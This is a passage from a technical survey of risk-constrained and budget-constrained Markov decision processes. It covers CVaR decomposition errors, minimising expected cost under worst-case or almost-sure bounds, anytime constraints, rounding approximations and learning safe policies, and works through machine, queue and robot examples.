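The error comes from the order of moves. The real controller picks an action in A, and the worst half of runs then depends on that action. In the backward calculation, Nature first picks the fraction of the worst half that comes from A, and the controller responds to it. If Nature draws more than 60% from A, the gamble becomes the better response, so Nature chooses exactly 60%. Either action then has a tail average of 100, and the result is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. This result overstates how well the controller can do, because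 the real controller will not know Nature's fraction when it acts.

This error is dangerous for safety because the method reports a lower tail cost than any policy can achieve. Hau and colleagues found a similar mistake in a published method for entropic value at risk, a criterion related to exponential cost, where it affects even the evaluation of a fixed policy. Methods that track the accumulated cost are correct. A decomposition for value at risk (the threshold that the total cost exceeds with probability at most α) is also correct, because the fractions and the actions are both chosen to lower the cost, so their order doesn't matter.

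The counterexample affected earlier work by Feinberg and Ding, who accept the result in the revised version of their paper. They show that the 2015 method computes a lower bound on the best CVaR, and they propose treating the quantity it does minimise as a criterion in its own right because that quantity is consistent over time. The bound is useful because a designer can compare it with the true CVaR of any candidate policy. If the two are close, no other policy can be much better. It is less clear that anyone wants the new criterion, since its value of 96 in the example is not the average cost of the worst half of runs under any policy.

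Another consistent alternative is nested CVaR, which applies the same fraction at every step. It needs no extra state variable, but its pessimism builds up quickly over successive steps. With α = 10%, a single fast shift counts as 10, so "always fast" counts as 20, although the worst 10% of that policy's runs average 11. In this example, nested CVaR is as pessimistic as minimax control.

Limiting CVaR can achieve what minimizing it does not. If the worst 1% of runs may cost at most 13 on average, the allowed policy with the lowest expected cost runs the machine fast and slows it down only after a breakdown, for an expected total of 2.2. But this result depends on the choice of 1%. The same limit on the worst 5% allows "always fast", because its worst 5% of runs cost 12 on average, and the machine can again break down twice.

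## Minimising expected cost under a worst-case bound

A limit on CVaR protects the machine only if the designer picks the right percentage of runs. The mixed problem of Coraluppi and Marcus avoids this choice by applying the limit to every run that can occur. The decision maker looks for the policy π that

minimises E[C] subject to J(π) ≤ d,

where C is the total cost and J(π) is the worst-case total under π, as in minimax control. The bound d must be at least the minimax value, which is the smallest worst-case total that any policy can guarantee. Otherwise no policy qualifies. If d equals the minimax value, the solution is the minimax policy with the lowest expected cost. If d is very large, the bound has no effect and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

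### Keeping the bound within reach

The decision maker first uses only the list of possible transitions, without their probabilities, to find the actions after which the bound can still be met. They then use the probabilities to minimise expected cost over those actions.

Let b be the remaining budget, which is d minus the cost already incurred. Let Wₙ(s) be the smallest worst-case total that any policy can guarantee over n more steps from state s, with W₀ = 0. The minimax recursion supplies these values. With n steps left, call an action a admissible in state s with budget b if

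c(s, a, s′) + Wₙ₋₁(s′) ≤ b for every s′ that a can lead to.

A policy meets the bound exactly when it takes only admissible actions. After an inadmissible action, some possible transition to a next state s′ leaves a budget smaller than Wₙ₋₁(s′), so at least one possible run exceeds d whatever the policy does afterwards. After an admissible action, the budget is at least Wₙ₋₁(s′) for every possible s′, so the minimax action in s′ is admissible and the controller can always continue. If every action is admissible, the final budget is at least W₀ = 0, so the total is at most d.

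The bound has now become a restriction on actions, and what remains is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (s, b):

Vₙ(s, b) = min Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + Vₙ₋₁(s′, b − c(s, a, s′)) ]

The minimum is over the admissible actions, and V₀ = 0. Coraluppi and Marcus give a more general recursion that also covers hidden states. They show that a policy attaining the minimum at every step is optimal among all policies that meet the bound, including those that use the whole history.

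For the two-shift machine, W₁ = 3 and W₂ = 6. With d = 13, the first stage gives:

| Situation | Remaining budget | Worst cost to come if fast now | Worst cost to come if slow now | Admissible speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shift | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Both |
| Second shift, after a clean fast shift | 13 | 10 | 3 | Both |
| Second shift, after a slow shift | 10 | 10 | 3 | Both |
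| Second shift, after a breakdown | 3 | 10 | 3 | Slow |

In the second shift, the operator runs fast where possible, at an expected cost of 1, and slow after a breakdown, at a cost of 3. Running fast in the first shift therefore has an expected total cost of 0.9 × (0 + 1) + 0.1 × (10 + 3) = 2.2, while running slow has one of 3 + 1 = 4. The optimal policy is the one with memory, which runs fast in the first shift.

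### Why past costs matter even when the state is visible

A controller that observes the state can ignore past costs when minimising either expected or worst-case cost, because they add the same amount to every continuation. In the mixed problem, the total must also stay within a fixed bound, so past costs can matter. After a breakdown, "fast" still has the lower expected cost, but its worst-case total rises from 10 to 20, which exceeds the bound.

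A policy that ignores past costs can meet the bound only by planning at least one slow shift in advance, so its expected cost is at least 4 instead of 2.2.

Remembering only the last shift is enough here but not in general. Suppose there are three shifts and the bound is 23. After a breakdown in the second shift, the operator can run fast again if the first shift had no breakdown, since the total cost so far is 10. If the machine broke in the first shift too, the total is 20 and the operator has to run slow.

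With n shifts left, running the machine fast is admissible if the budget is at least 10 + 3(n − 1), which covers one breakdown now and slow running afterwards. The operator therefore keeps 3 in reserve for every later shift. A fast shift without a breakdown frees the 3 reserved for it, while a breakdown uses 7 more than that reserve.

Under a worst-case bound, an operator can re-plan partway through a run by subtracting the breakdowns so far from the limit, because every run must meet the limit on its own. An operator who solves the problem again after a breakdown, with a remaining budget of 3, gets the same plan for the second shift as before. Subtraction gives the wrong plan under a bound on expected breakdowns, because runs with few breakdowns can offset runs with many.

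### A commuter's version

Computer scientists later posed the same problem under the name "beyond worst-case synthesis". *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a commuter who has to reach work within an hour and wants the shortest average journey. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling always meets the limit and averages 45 minutes. The best plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.

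Bruyère and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had considered such strategies before, although the report by Coraluppi and Marcus came fifteen years earlier. Their method is much the same as the one in that report. They copy each state once for every possible running total, delete the copies from which the bound cannot be guaranteed, and minimise expected cost in the model that remains.

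The model differs in listing the environment's possible moves separately from their probabilities, so a listed move may have probability zero. The worst-case guarantee covers every listed move, while the expected cost weights each move by its probability. An engineer can therefore protect against an event that has never occurred without inventing a probability for it.

Tracking the running total can require a lot of memory. Suppose a traveller can take a road that costs 6, or attempt a short cut that costs 2 per attempt and works half the time. To keep the total below 13, the traveller can make at most three attempts before taking the road. Allowing up to three attempts lowers the expected cost from 6 to 4.25, with a worst-case total of 12. In a family of examples constructed by Bruyère and colleagues, the number of attempts the traveller must count grows in proportion to the bound.

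If all costs are whole numbers, the enlarged model has at most about d copies of each state, so 1,000 states and a bound of d = 500 give around 500,000 pairs. Stating the same costs in cents instead of dollars multiplies this by 100. The method is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time depends on the size of the numbers, not just on how many digits they have. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard.

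### Efficient policies

As the bound rises, the best policy for the two-shift machine changes only at 13 and 20.

| Bound d | Best policy | Expected total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | None | – | – |
| From 6 to just under 13 | Always slow | 6 | 6 |
| From 13 to just under 20 | Fast, then slow only after a breakdown | 2.2 | 13 |
| 20 or more | Always fast | 2 | 20 |

Lowering the worst total from 20 to 13 adds only 0.2 to the expected cost, but lowering it further to 6 adds another 3.8. A bound of 12 also adds the extra 3.8, because no policy has a worst total strictly between 6 and 13. Computing the whole table before choosing d is therefore a good idea.

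Coraluppi and Marcus describe such tables with terms borrowed partly from portfolio theory. One policy dominates another if its expected cost and worst-case cost are both no higher. They treat policies with the same two costs as one, and call a policy efficient if no other policy dominates it. For the two-shift machine, the three policies in the table are the efficient ones.

They then apply three tests to a family of policies indexed by a parameter, such as d. The family is efficient if every policy in it is efficient. It is complete if it also contains every efficient policy. It is monotonic if moving the parameter one way never raises the expected cost and moving it the other way never raises the worst-case cost.

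The family of solutions to the mixed problem passes all three tests, with one qualification about ties. Let π be a solution for the bound d, and suppose another policy dominates it. That policy also meets the bound, so its expected cost cannot be lower than π's. It must therefore have the same expected cost and a lower worst case. For example, if two solutions for d = 15 both cost 2.2 on average and their worst totals are 13 and 15, only the first is efficient. Coraluppi and Marcus state that the solutions are efficient by construction, which is true if the decision maker breaks such ties in favour of the lower worst case.

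To prove completeness, let d be the worst-case cost of any efficient policy. The solution for this d has expected and worst-case costs no higher than the policy's, so it dominates the policy unless the two are the same. Since no policy dominates an efficient one, they are the same.

Raising the bound from d₁ to d₂ only adds policies to the choice, so the lowest expected cost cannot rise. The worst case of the solution cannot fall. If the solution for d₂ had a lower worst case than the solution for d₁, it would dominate that solution, because its expected cost is no higher. This is impossible because the solution for d₁ is efficient.

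A designer can therefore adjust d in one direction until the trade-off looks right, without missing an efficient policy or selecting a bad one. By contrast, raising the exponential criterion's parameter γ can select a policy that is worse on both objectives. Coraluppi and Marcus (2000) conclude in the journal version, *Mixed risk-neutral/minimax control of discrete-time, finite-state Markov decision processes*, that the mixed family trades off the two objectives more effectively but requires a more complex controller.

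A weighted sum of expected cost and worst-case cost would not do the same job. With three shifts, the machine has five efficient policies.

| Expected total | Worst total |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9 |
| 3.58 | 16 |
| 3.4 | 20 |
| 3.02 | 23 |
| 3 | 30 |

Suppose a designer minimises the expected total plus w times the worst total. The policy with a worst total of 20 beats the one with 16 only if w is below 0.045, and beats the one with 23 only if w is above about 0.127, so no value of w makes it optimal. It is still the best policy for an operator who can tolerate a worst total of at most 20.

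### Why a coin cannot help

Efficient policies do not need to randomise. Suppose a decision maker chooses policy 1 with probability q, strictly between 0 and 1, and policy 2 otherwise. Any run possible under either policy can then occur, so the mixture's worst-case cost is the larger of the two worst-case costs. Its expected cost is only the weighted average of the two expected costs.

If policy 1 has the lower expected cost, it dominates the mixture, because its expected cost is below the mixture's and its worst case is no higher. The same argument applies if policy 2 has the lower expected cost. If the expected costs are equal but the worst cases differ, the policy with the lower worst case dominates the mixture. If the worst cases are equal too, the mixture has the same expected cost and worst case as each policy. The same reasoning covers randomising at every step, because the decision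 maker could make all the random choices in advance, which amounts to drawing one deterministic policy.

For example, choosing "always fast" or "always slow" with equal probability gives an expected cost of 4 and a worst total of 20. The policy with memory has a lower expected cost and a lower worst total.

Bounds on expected cost differ because a mixture of policies averages the constrained cost as well as the objective. An equal mixture of a policy that breaks the limit and one that is too cautious can meet the limit exactly. This is why the limit of 0.15 breakdowns requires randomisation, and why the result in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* allows one extra action for each bound. Under a worst-case bound, a policy that breaks the limit still breaks it when the controller uses it only half the time, so a hospital or regulator that refuses randomised policies loses nothing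 under the mixed criterion. Under the limit of 0.15 breakdowns, refusing to randomise raises the machine's expected lost output from 1.5 to 2.7, or to 3 if the operator also has no memory.

### A budget for a different cost

The worst-case bound can apply to a different cost from the one the decision maker minimises. Piunovskiy minimises the expected total of one cost, c₀, while keeping the total of a second cost, c₁, at or below d with probability one. The two totals can have different discount factors, β₀ and β₁. He assumes that both costs are non-negative, so once the total of c₁ exceeds d, it stays above d.

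Piunovskiy adds the accumulated second cost to the state, so that the infinite penalty for exceeding the bound d can be written as a cost of individual steps. Minimising expected cost in the enlarged model then solves the constrained problem. Under continuity conditions that allow infinitely many states and actions, he shows that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the time, the state and the accumulated cost.

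The time can be removed too. If W is the discounted amount spent over the first t steps, he defines the remaining budget as

b = (d − W)/β₁ᵗ,

which expresses it in the units of the present step. Spending c₁ changes it to (b − c₁)/β₁. The Bellman equation is then the same at every step:

V(s, b) = minₐ { c₀(s, a) + β₀ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, (b − c₁(s, a))/β₁) }

where V is infinite if b is negative. When c₀ is bounded, the equation has only one bounded, suitably continuous solution on the pairs (s, b) from which the bound is achievable. The method also finds all the optimal policies of this form, whereas a linear programme normally returns one.

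Dividing by β₁ makes the unused budget grow. With β₁ = 0.9 and a budget of 10, a cost of 1 leaves 9/0.9 = 10, so the controller can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever. If the first step has no cost, the budget rises to about 11.1.

The method also extends to several budgets, one for each resource. In *Dynamic programming equations for constrained stochastic control*, Chen and Blankenship (2002) had already used dynamic programming for several constrained problems, including one with a discounted minimax objective.

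### Spending a service budget in a queue

Piunovskiy's example is a queue with room for one customer. At each step a customer arrives with probability p. If the server is busy, the customer leaves and the operator incurs a penalty. The server finishes the current job with probability q₀ at normal speed, or with a higher probability q₁ at high speed, which costs e per step. The operator wants to lose as few customers as possible while never letting the total cost of high speed exceed d.

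If the losses are discounted but the spending is not, the only optimal policy is to use high speed whenever the server is busy and at least e of the budget remains. With a budget of 3e, for example, the operator uses high speed in the first three busy steps.

The proof compares using high speed now with delaying it. Suppose first that the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. If the operator would run out of money anyway and the server would be busy again later, delaying only swaps a fast step with a slow one. Each run can then be paired with one that has the same probability and total busy time, so the expected losses are equal. Otherwise, delaying wastes money that could have been used to free the server sooner. Using high speed immediately is therefore optimal for every finite horizon. This also holds with discounting, because a discounted total is the expected total up to a random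 stopping time.

If the spending is discounted too, the operator can benefit from waiting. Suppose d = e = 1 and β₁ = 0.5. Spending 1 immediately leaves no budget. If the operator waits one step first, the budget grows to 2, and spending 1 then leaves (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2 for the next step, so the operator can use high speed at every busy step from then on.

Piunovskiy proves that using high speed at once is still optimal if β₀ is at most 0.5, when the losses in the next few steps dominate. This condition is restrictive, and waiting can be better when it fails. With β₀ = 0.9, p = 0.5, q₀ = 0.25 and q₁ = 0.5, and the server busy at the start, using high speed at once saves about 0.15 discounted customers compared with never using it, while waiting one step before using it saves about 0.69.

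When the operator bounds only expected spending, many policies are optimal. Money left over in one run can pay for high speed in another, so a range of probabilities for using high speed usually gives the same expected loss. The almost-sure bound prevents this transfer between runs, so the operator can no longer choose from a range of probabilities.

### Processes that never end

The mixed problem can continue forever when the total cost is discounted. The optimal policy then depends on the past through the rescaled budget, in a way that gradually weakens the bound.

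Suppose the machine runs forever with β = 0.9, so that the minimax cost is 30. Running fast is admissible if the budget after a breakdown is at least 30, which requires (b − 10)/0.9 ≥ 30, or b ≥ 37. With d = 37, the operator can start fast, but a breakdown in the first shift forces slow running forever. After ten clean shifts the budget is above 100, the cost of breaking down at every shift from then on, so the bound has no further effect. With d = 31, the operator has to run slow for the first 19 shifts before fast running becomes admissible.

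A discounted bound therefore restrains the controller mostly at the start. If a disaster in the hundredth shift would be as bad as one in the first, the designer should bound an undiscounted total over a fixed period instead.

As in minimax control, Coraluppi and Marcus approximate the infinite-horizon problem by a finite-horizon one and follow any fixed policy after the horizon. For any ε > 0, a long enough horizon gives an expected cost within ε of the optimum and a worst-case cost below d + ε. The worst-case cost may exceed d because the finite-horizon plan can use up the entire bound, leaving no room for the small costs that follow.

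Aiming for d − ε does not reliably solve this, because the lowest achievable expected cost can jump as the bound falls. In the two-shift example, lowering the bound from 13 to 12.99 raises the expected cost from 2.2 to 6. By contrast, when the bound is on an expected cost and a strictly feasible policy exists, a small safety margin raises the optimal cost only slightly.

Coraluppi and Marcus say that the slack is necessary in general for this kind of approximation. But the controller can avoid it when it knows the exact minimax values of the infinite-horizon problem, as it often can when it observes the state. It uses those values to decide which actions are admissible before the horizon, then follows the minimax policy, so the total cost never exceeds d. The optimal policy also takes only admissible actions before the horizon, so it cannot cost less on average over those steps. Any loss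 can come only from the later costs, which discounting makes as small as required.

### Bounding a long-run average

Long-run averages require a different method. A finite stretch of bad luck does not change the average, so no single breakdown uses up the budget. Bruyère and colleagues point out that deleting inadmissible moves from a finite model does not work here, because the policies that meet the worst-case bound have no obvious finite description.

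*Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) distinguishes a sure guarantee, which covers every run consistent with the policy, from an almost-sure guarantee, which may fail on runs whose total probability is zero. The two are equivalent for finite horizons and for discounted totals of non-negative costs. In the discounted case, this is because a run that exceeds the bound does so after finitely many steps, and those steps have non-zero probability.

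Sure and almost-sure bounds on a long-run average cost can differ greatly. A machine that always runs fast has an average cost of 1 per shift with probability 1. But in one possible run, which has probability 0, it breaks in every shift and costs 10 per shift. Always running fast therefore satisfies a bound of 5 per shift almost surely, but not surely.

The operator can meet the sure bound by running slow whenever the average so far is above 5. With probability 1, the average eventually stays at or below 5, so the expected long-run cost is still 1. The rule requires a record of the total, which can grow without limit. A controller with finite memory has to run slow in some positive fraction of shifts, so it costs slightly more than 1. Bruyère and colleagues found the same advantage of unlimited memory for long-run averages.

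### When the state is hidden

If the controller cannot observe the state, it needs two summaries of the past. It uses the belief, which is the probability distribution over the possible states, to compute the expected cost. It uses the minimax statistic m, which records the largest accumulated cost consistent with each possible state, to check the bound. Coraluppi and Marcus show that these two summaries are enough. For each m, the lowest expected cost is a concave, piecewise linear function of the belief, as in ordinary problems with hidden states. Once the designer has discarded the values of m from which the bound cannot be met, existing algorithms can therefore solve the problem separately for each remaining m.

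The computation can be enormous. As in minimax control, the number of values of m can grow exponentially with the horizon, and the number of linear pieces in the cost function grows even faster. With two actions, two observations and 10 steps left, Coraluppi and Marcus give an upper bound of 2¹⁰²³ pieces, but that factor is the same in an ordinary problem with hidden states. They also point out that two values of m that leave the same budgets need only one calculation.

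Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, found a more practical method for discounted problems in which the controller can observe the rewards. In their example, a robot mines ore of unknown type, with a 0.9 probability that it is the common type. The robot earns 100 for the ore, and each step of delay halves its value. A type-specific mining mode works immediately if the robot guesses the type correctly and fails catastrophically otherwise. A safe mode works 60% of the time and does nothing otherwise. A sensor reveals the type but takes one step.

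| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the common type | 45 | 0 |
| Safe mode up to twice, then the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Safe mode once, then the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Sensor first | 25 | 25 |

If the payoff must be at least 5 in every run, the second plan is best. A failed attempt in safe mode is equally likely for both types, so it does not change the robot's belief. However, the robot tries again after one failure and uses the sensor after two, because delay raises the required payoff in present units from 5 to 10 and then to 20. After two failures, another attempt in safe mode can guarantee only 12.5, while the sensor guarantees 25. A policy based on the belief alone cannot make this switch.

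When rewards are visible, the statistic m reduces to the accumulated reward and the set of possible states. The best guaranteed future payoff depends only on that set, not on the probabilities, so Chatterjee and colleagues compute it in advance. A planner then simulates possible futures to estimate expected payoffs, but chooses only among the admissible actions. The guarantee holds even if the planner's probability estimates are poor, as long as the list of possible transitions and observations is right. The designer can also stop the advance calculation early and still have a valid guarantee, because the unfinished values never exceed the best guaranteed payoff.

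In theory the advance calculation can take exponential time, but for a rock-sampling task with about 10,000 states it took 184 seconds, and each decision then took 0.8 seconds. The average payoff was about 15.7 for guarantees between 0 and 6, and fell to 11.3 for guarantees above 6.5. When the controller cannot see the rewards, computing the guaranteed payoffs exactly is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in automata theory, but safe approximations are possible.

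### Allowing a small chance of failure

Guaranteeing the bound on every run may be impossible or may raise the expected cost too much. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the guarantee by requiring only that the payoff reach its threshold with a stated probability, and gives the first algorithm for this version with hidden states. For problems with visible states, Piunovskiy describes a method by Chen and Blankenship that adds the required probability to the state alongside the remaining budget.

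With this change, tossing a coin can again lower the expected cost. Suppose the machine's total cost must be at most 13 in at least 99.5% of runs. The operator runs fast in the first shift and, after a breakdown, tosses a fair coin to choose the speed of the second. Two breakdowns then occur with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, exactly the probability allowed, and the expected total is 2.1. Every deterministic policy that meets the requirement has an expected total of at least 2.2. The coin policy is not efficient, since "always fast" has the same worst total of 20 and a lower expected total of 2. But "always fast" is twice as likely to reach 20, and neither the expected total nor the worst total measures that probability.

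## Computing and learning policies that never exceed a budget

To keep its total cost within a fixed bound, a controller must include the remaining budget in its state, so the computation grows with the number of possible totals. For the machine, the total depends only on the number of slow shifts and breakdowns, so 20 shifts give at most 231 possible totals. But if the repair bill were different in every shift, each fast shift could double the number of totals, and 20 shifts could give more than a million.

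### Budgets that hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study anytime constraints, under which the accumulated cost may not exceed the budget at any step of any possible run. If costs are never negative, this is the same as bounding the final total, because the total never falls. The two constraints differ when some actions reduce the total. Suppose a car with a full 50-litre tank follows a route that burns 60 litres before reaching a station, where the driver buys 30. The net use is 30 litres, which satisfies an almost-sure bound of 50 on the final total, but an anytime constraint rules out the route because the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

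McMahan and Zhu turn the problem into an ordinary MDP in four steps.

1. Start with the initial state and a total of 0.
2. For each pair of state and total found so far, keep only the actions that cannot push the total over the budget in this step.
3. Add every new pair that these actions can lead to, and repeat until the horizon.
4. Solve the resulting MDP backwards, giving infinite cost to any pair that has no action left.

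The forward pass lists only totals that can occur, but it checks the budget just one step ahead, so it can reach dead ends. Suppose the two-shift machine has a budget of 12. A fast first shift costs at most 10, so step 2 keeps it. But after a breakdown, even a slow shift would bring the total to 13, so that pair has infinite cost, and the backward pass rejects the fast first shift. Coraluppi and Marcus avoid such dead ends by computing the minimax values first.

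The running time is proportional to the cost diversity, McMahan and Zhu's term for the largest number of different total costs possible at any one step. If every cost is a whole number with k binary digits, there are at most H × 2ᵏ⁺¹ total costs over H steps. With 10 digits and 20 steps, this bound is 40,960. Adding a second budget squares the bound, to about 1.7 billion.

McMahan and Zhu point out that computers use fixed precision, so their algorithm takes polynomial time in practice. This guarantee has little practical value, because with 64 digits and 20 steps the bound is about 7 × 10²⁰ totals. They acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation at high precision.

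### A knapsack problem in disguise

No method is likely to avoid this growth entirely, because the problem is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this using the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Suppose customers offer the operator a series of optional jobs, each with a known income and a known amount of wear, and total wear must stay below a limit. Choosing the jobs that bring the most income is a knapsack problem. It is also an MDP with one state, two actions and no randomness, so the difficulty comes entirely from the budget. Randomising the choice of jobs does not make the problem easier, because the limit must hold for every random outcome.

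In formal verification, where researchers look for controllers with provable properties, Bruyère and colleagues had already proved that minimising expected cost under a worst-case bound is NP-hard. With a single budget and non-negative costs, that problem is nearly the same as the one with anytime constraints, although McMahan and Zhu call their paper the first formal study of such constraints. They add results on several budgets, costs that actions can recover, and approximation. Chatterjee and colleagues found that hidden states make the computation even harder.

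The minimax recursion quickly finds a policy that meets a single budget, but finding any policy that meets two budgets is NP-hard. Suppose the jobs are compulsory, but the operator can assign each one to either of two machines, and each machine's wear limit is half of the total wear. A plan within both limits exists only if the jobs split into two groups with equal wear. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm that always found a feasible policy, however far from optimal, would therefore also solve the partition problem efficiently.

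### Rounding the costs

Since feasibility itself is hard, McMahan and Zhu relax the budget slightly. They round each cost down to a multiple of a unit ℓ and track the rounded total. This total never exceeds the true one, so every policy that meets the budget under the true costs also meets it under the rounded costs. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore has an expected cost no higher than the true optimum. Rounding lowers the cost of each step by less than ℓ, so over H steps the policy exceeds the budget by at most Hℓ. Setting ℓ = ε/H limits the excess to ε.

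If the budget must hold exactly, the designer can run the same method with a budget of d − ε, so that the total stays within d despite the rounding error. The expected cost is then at most the optimum for a budget of d − ε, which may be much higher than the optimum for d.

Suppose there are three optional jobs and total wear must not exceed 10.

| Job | Wear | Wear rounded down | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
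| A | 5.8 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3.9 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |

With ℓ = 1 and three steps, the possible excess is 3, so the strict version uses a budget of 7.

| Method | Jobs accepted | Lost income | True wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A and B | 2 | 9.7 |
| Rounded, budget 10 | A, B and C | 0 | 11.5 |
| Rounded, budget 7 | A and C | 4 | 7.6 |

The first rounded plan loses no income but exceeds the limit by 1.5. The strict plan stays within the limit but loses twice as much income as necessary. That loss is still below the guaranteed maximum of 6, which is the smallest loss possible under a true limit of 7.

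Three jobs have only eight possible totals, so rounding is pointless, but 30 jobs can have more than a billion. To keep the excess below 3 with 30 jobs, the operator would round to multiples of 0.1, which leaves at most 101 totals within the budget.

Even a tiny safety margin can make the optimum much worse, because the optimum can jump as the budget changes, as it does for the two-shift machine just below a budget of 13. Rounding also becomes less effective when actions can recover cost, because individual costs can be much larger than the budget and the number of rounded totals grows with the largest cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that efficient approximation requires some limit on the size of the costs.

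With only one budget, an algorithm can give up a little income instead of exceeding the limit. For the jobs, the operator can round the incomes instead of the wear and, for each rounded total income, keep the plan with the least wear. The limit then holds exactly, and only the income is approximate. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) cites an earlier algorithm with this kind of guarantee for a broad class of single constraints, including almost-sure and anytime ones. McMahan and Zhu's claim that their approximation is the best possible in the worst case is therefore convincing only for two or more budgets.

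### How well rounding worked in tests

McMahan and Zhu tested their methods on problems like the optional jobs, with each cost and reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. With 100 steps and an allowed excess of 10%, the rounded method took at most 2 seconds, and with an allowed excess of 100% it took 0.0008 seconds.

The timing test provides little evidence about the quality of the policies. Its budget was 100, and the total of 100 costs of at most 1 each cannot exceed that, so the constraint had no effect. The comparison with the exact method has a similar weakness. It used up to 16 steps and budgets of 0.1 and 10. Accepting all 16 jobs costs only 8 on average, so the larger budget seldom mattered, and it is not surprising that the two methods found equally good policies.

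A third, more informative test compared the rounded method, which earns at least the optimum but may overspend, with the strict version, which never overspends but may earn less. The optimum therefore lies between their two values. With a budget of 10 and up to 50 steps, where accepting every job would cost about 25, these values were close even in the worst of ten trials, so the strict version was nearly optimal on these problems. However, random costs are much easier than the worst cases in the hardness proof, and McMahan and Zhu only conjecture that the method does well when costs are as evenly spread as these.

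### One method for several kinds of bound

McMahan extends the approach to almost-sure, probability and expectation bounds, to their anytime versions, and to problems that combine several types. For finite models, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a policy that exceeds each bound by at most ε and has an expected cost no higher than the optimum. No polynomial-time algorithm, even an approximate one, was previously known for probability bounds, although researchers had studied the problem for more than a decade. The same was true for several expectation bounds when the policy must be deterministic, for example in a hospital that refuses randomised policies.

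The algorithm adds an artificial budget to the state. At each step the controller chooses an action and a budget for every possible next state, much like the allowances of Chen and Blankenship. With 20 possible next states and 10 possible budgets for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to check individually. McMahan's algorithm instead goes through the next states one at a time and stores only the rounded amount used so far. With 100 rounded levels, this takes about 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 operations.

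The algorithm requires a constrained cost that can be computed backwards by combining the costs of the next states, for example with a weighted sum for an expectation or a maximum for a worst case. The combining operation must not magnify rounding errors. If the model has continuous states, the algorithm has to approximate the states too, so the policy can fall short of the optimum by ε as well as exceed the bound by ε. The continuous-state version covers expectation, almost-sure and anytime bounds.

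An additive error matters most when the bound is small. If a manager accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, an error of 0.01 in that probability would make the limit meaningless. The designer would need a much smaller ε, which requires finer rounding and more computation.

### Learning how much budget each action needs

All these methods start from a list of the possible transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows how to learn the safety part of the problem from samples. In its model, each transition causes either one unit of damage or none, and total damage must stay within a limit d with probability 1.

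For each state s and action a, let k(s, a) be the smallest remaining budget with which the controller can take a and still guarantee the limit. It satisfies

k(s, a) = max [ damage(s, a, s′) + minₐ′ k(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the possible next states s′, and damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. This is the minimax recursion with costs of 0 and 1. Without discounting it has many solutions, since adding the same number to every k gives another one. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

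If damage means a breakdown, then k is 0 for a slow shift and 1 for a fast one, because the operator can always run slow afterwards. An operator with no budget left must run slow. In general, a policy meets the limit exactly when it never takes an action whose k exceeds the remaining budget. If k(s, a) is greater than d, the action is unsafe in that state even if no damage has occurred yet.

The recursion depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are, so the learner only has to see each possible outcome once. If every possible outcome has probability at least μ, the chance of missing a given one in N tries is at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, which is below e^(−μN). With S states and A actions there are at most 2S²A outcomes to see, counting each transition with and without damage. To see all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to try each action in each state

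N = (1/μ) log(2S²A/δ)

times. For 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,700 tries per pair. Castellano and colleagues contrast it with learning a nearly optimal policy, which also requires estimating the probabilities. Ignoring logarithms and constants, that takes about 1/((1 − β)³ε²) tries per pair, or 100,000 when β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, compared with 1/μ = 100 here.

The number of tries each pair needs depends on μ, and is about 17 million if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million. As with Heger's Q̂-learning, a missed outcome makes an action look safer than it is, and the learner has to experience damage to learn about it, so in practice it needs a simulator.

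Their experiment has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and returns to the same state, while going right ends the run. With an almost-sure limit of 5 on damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, earning 5 every time. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, a stationary policy can also earn 5 on average by going left with probability 5/6 at each step. But its damage exceeds 5 in about a third of runs, because the probability of going left at least six times is (5/6)⁶, or about 0.33.

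The histograms in the paper show how widely the damage varies under the stationary policy. The expectation bound does not require this variation, because going left exactly five times also satisfies the bound and earns the same average reward.

### Giving the budget to a neural network

A table of k or of accumulated costs is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements. A neural network can instead take the remaining budget as an extra input and generalise between budgets. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this by changing the environment instead of the learning algorithm. Its wrapper subtracts each safety cost from the budget, shows the learner the fraction remaining, and replaces the ordinary cost with a large penalty n at every step after the budget runs out. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified environment.

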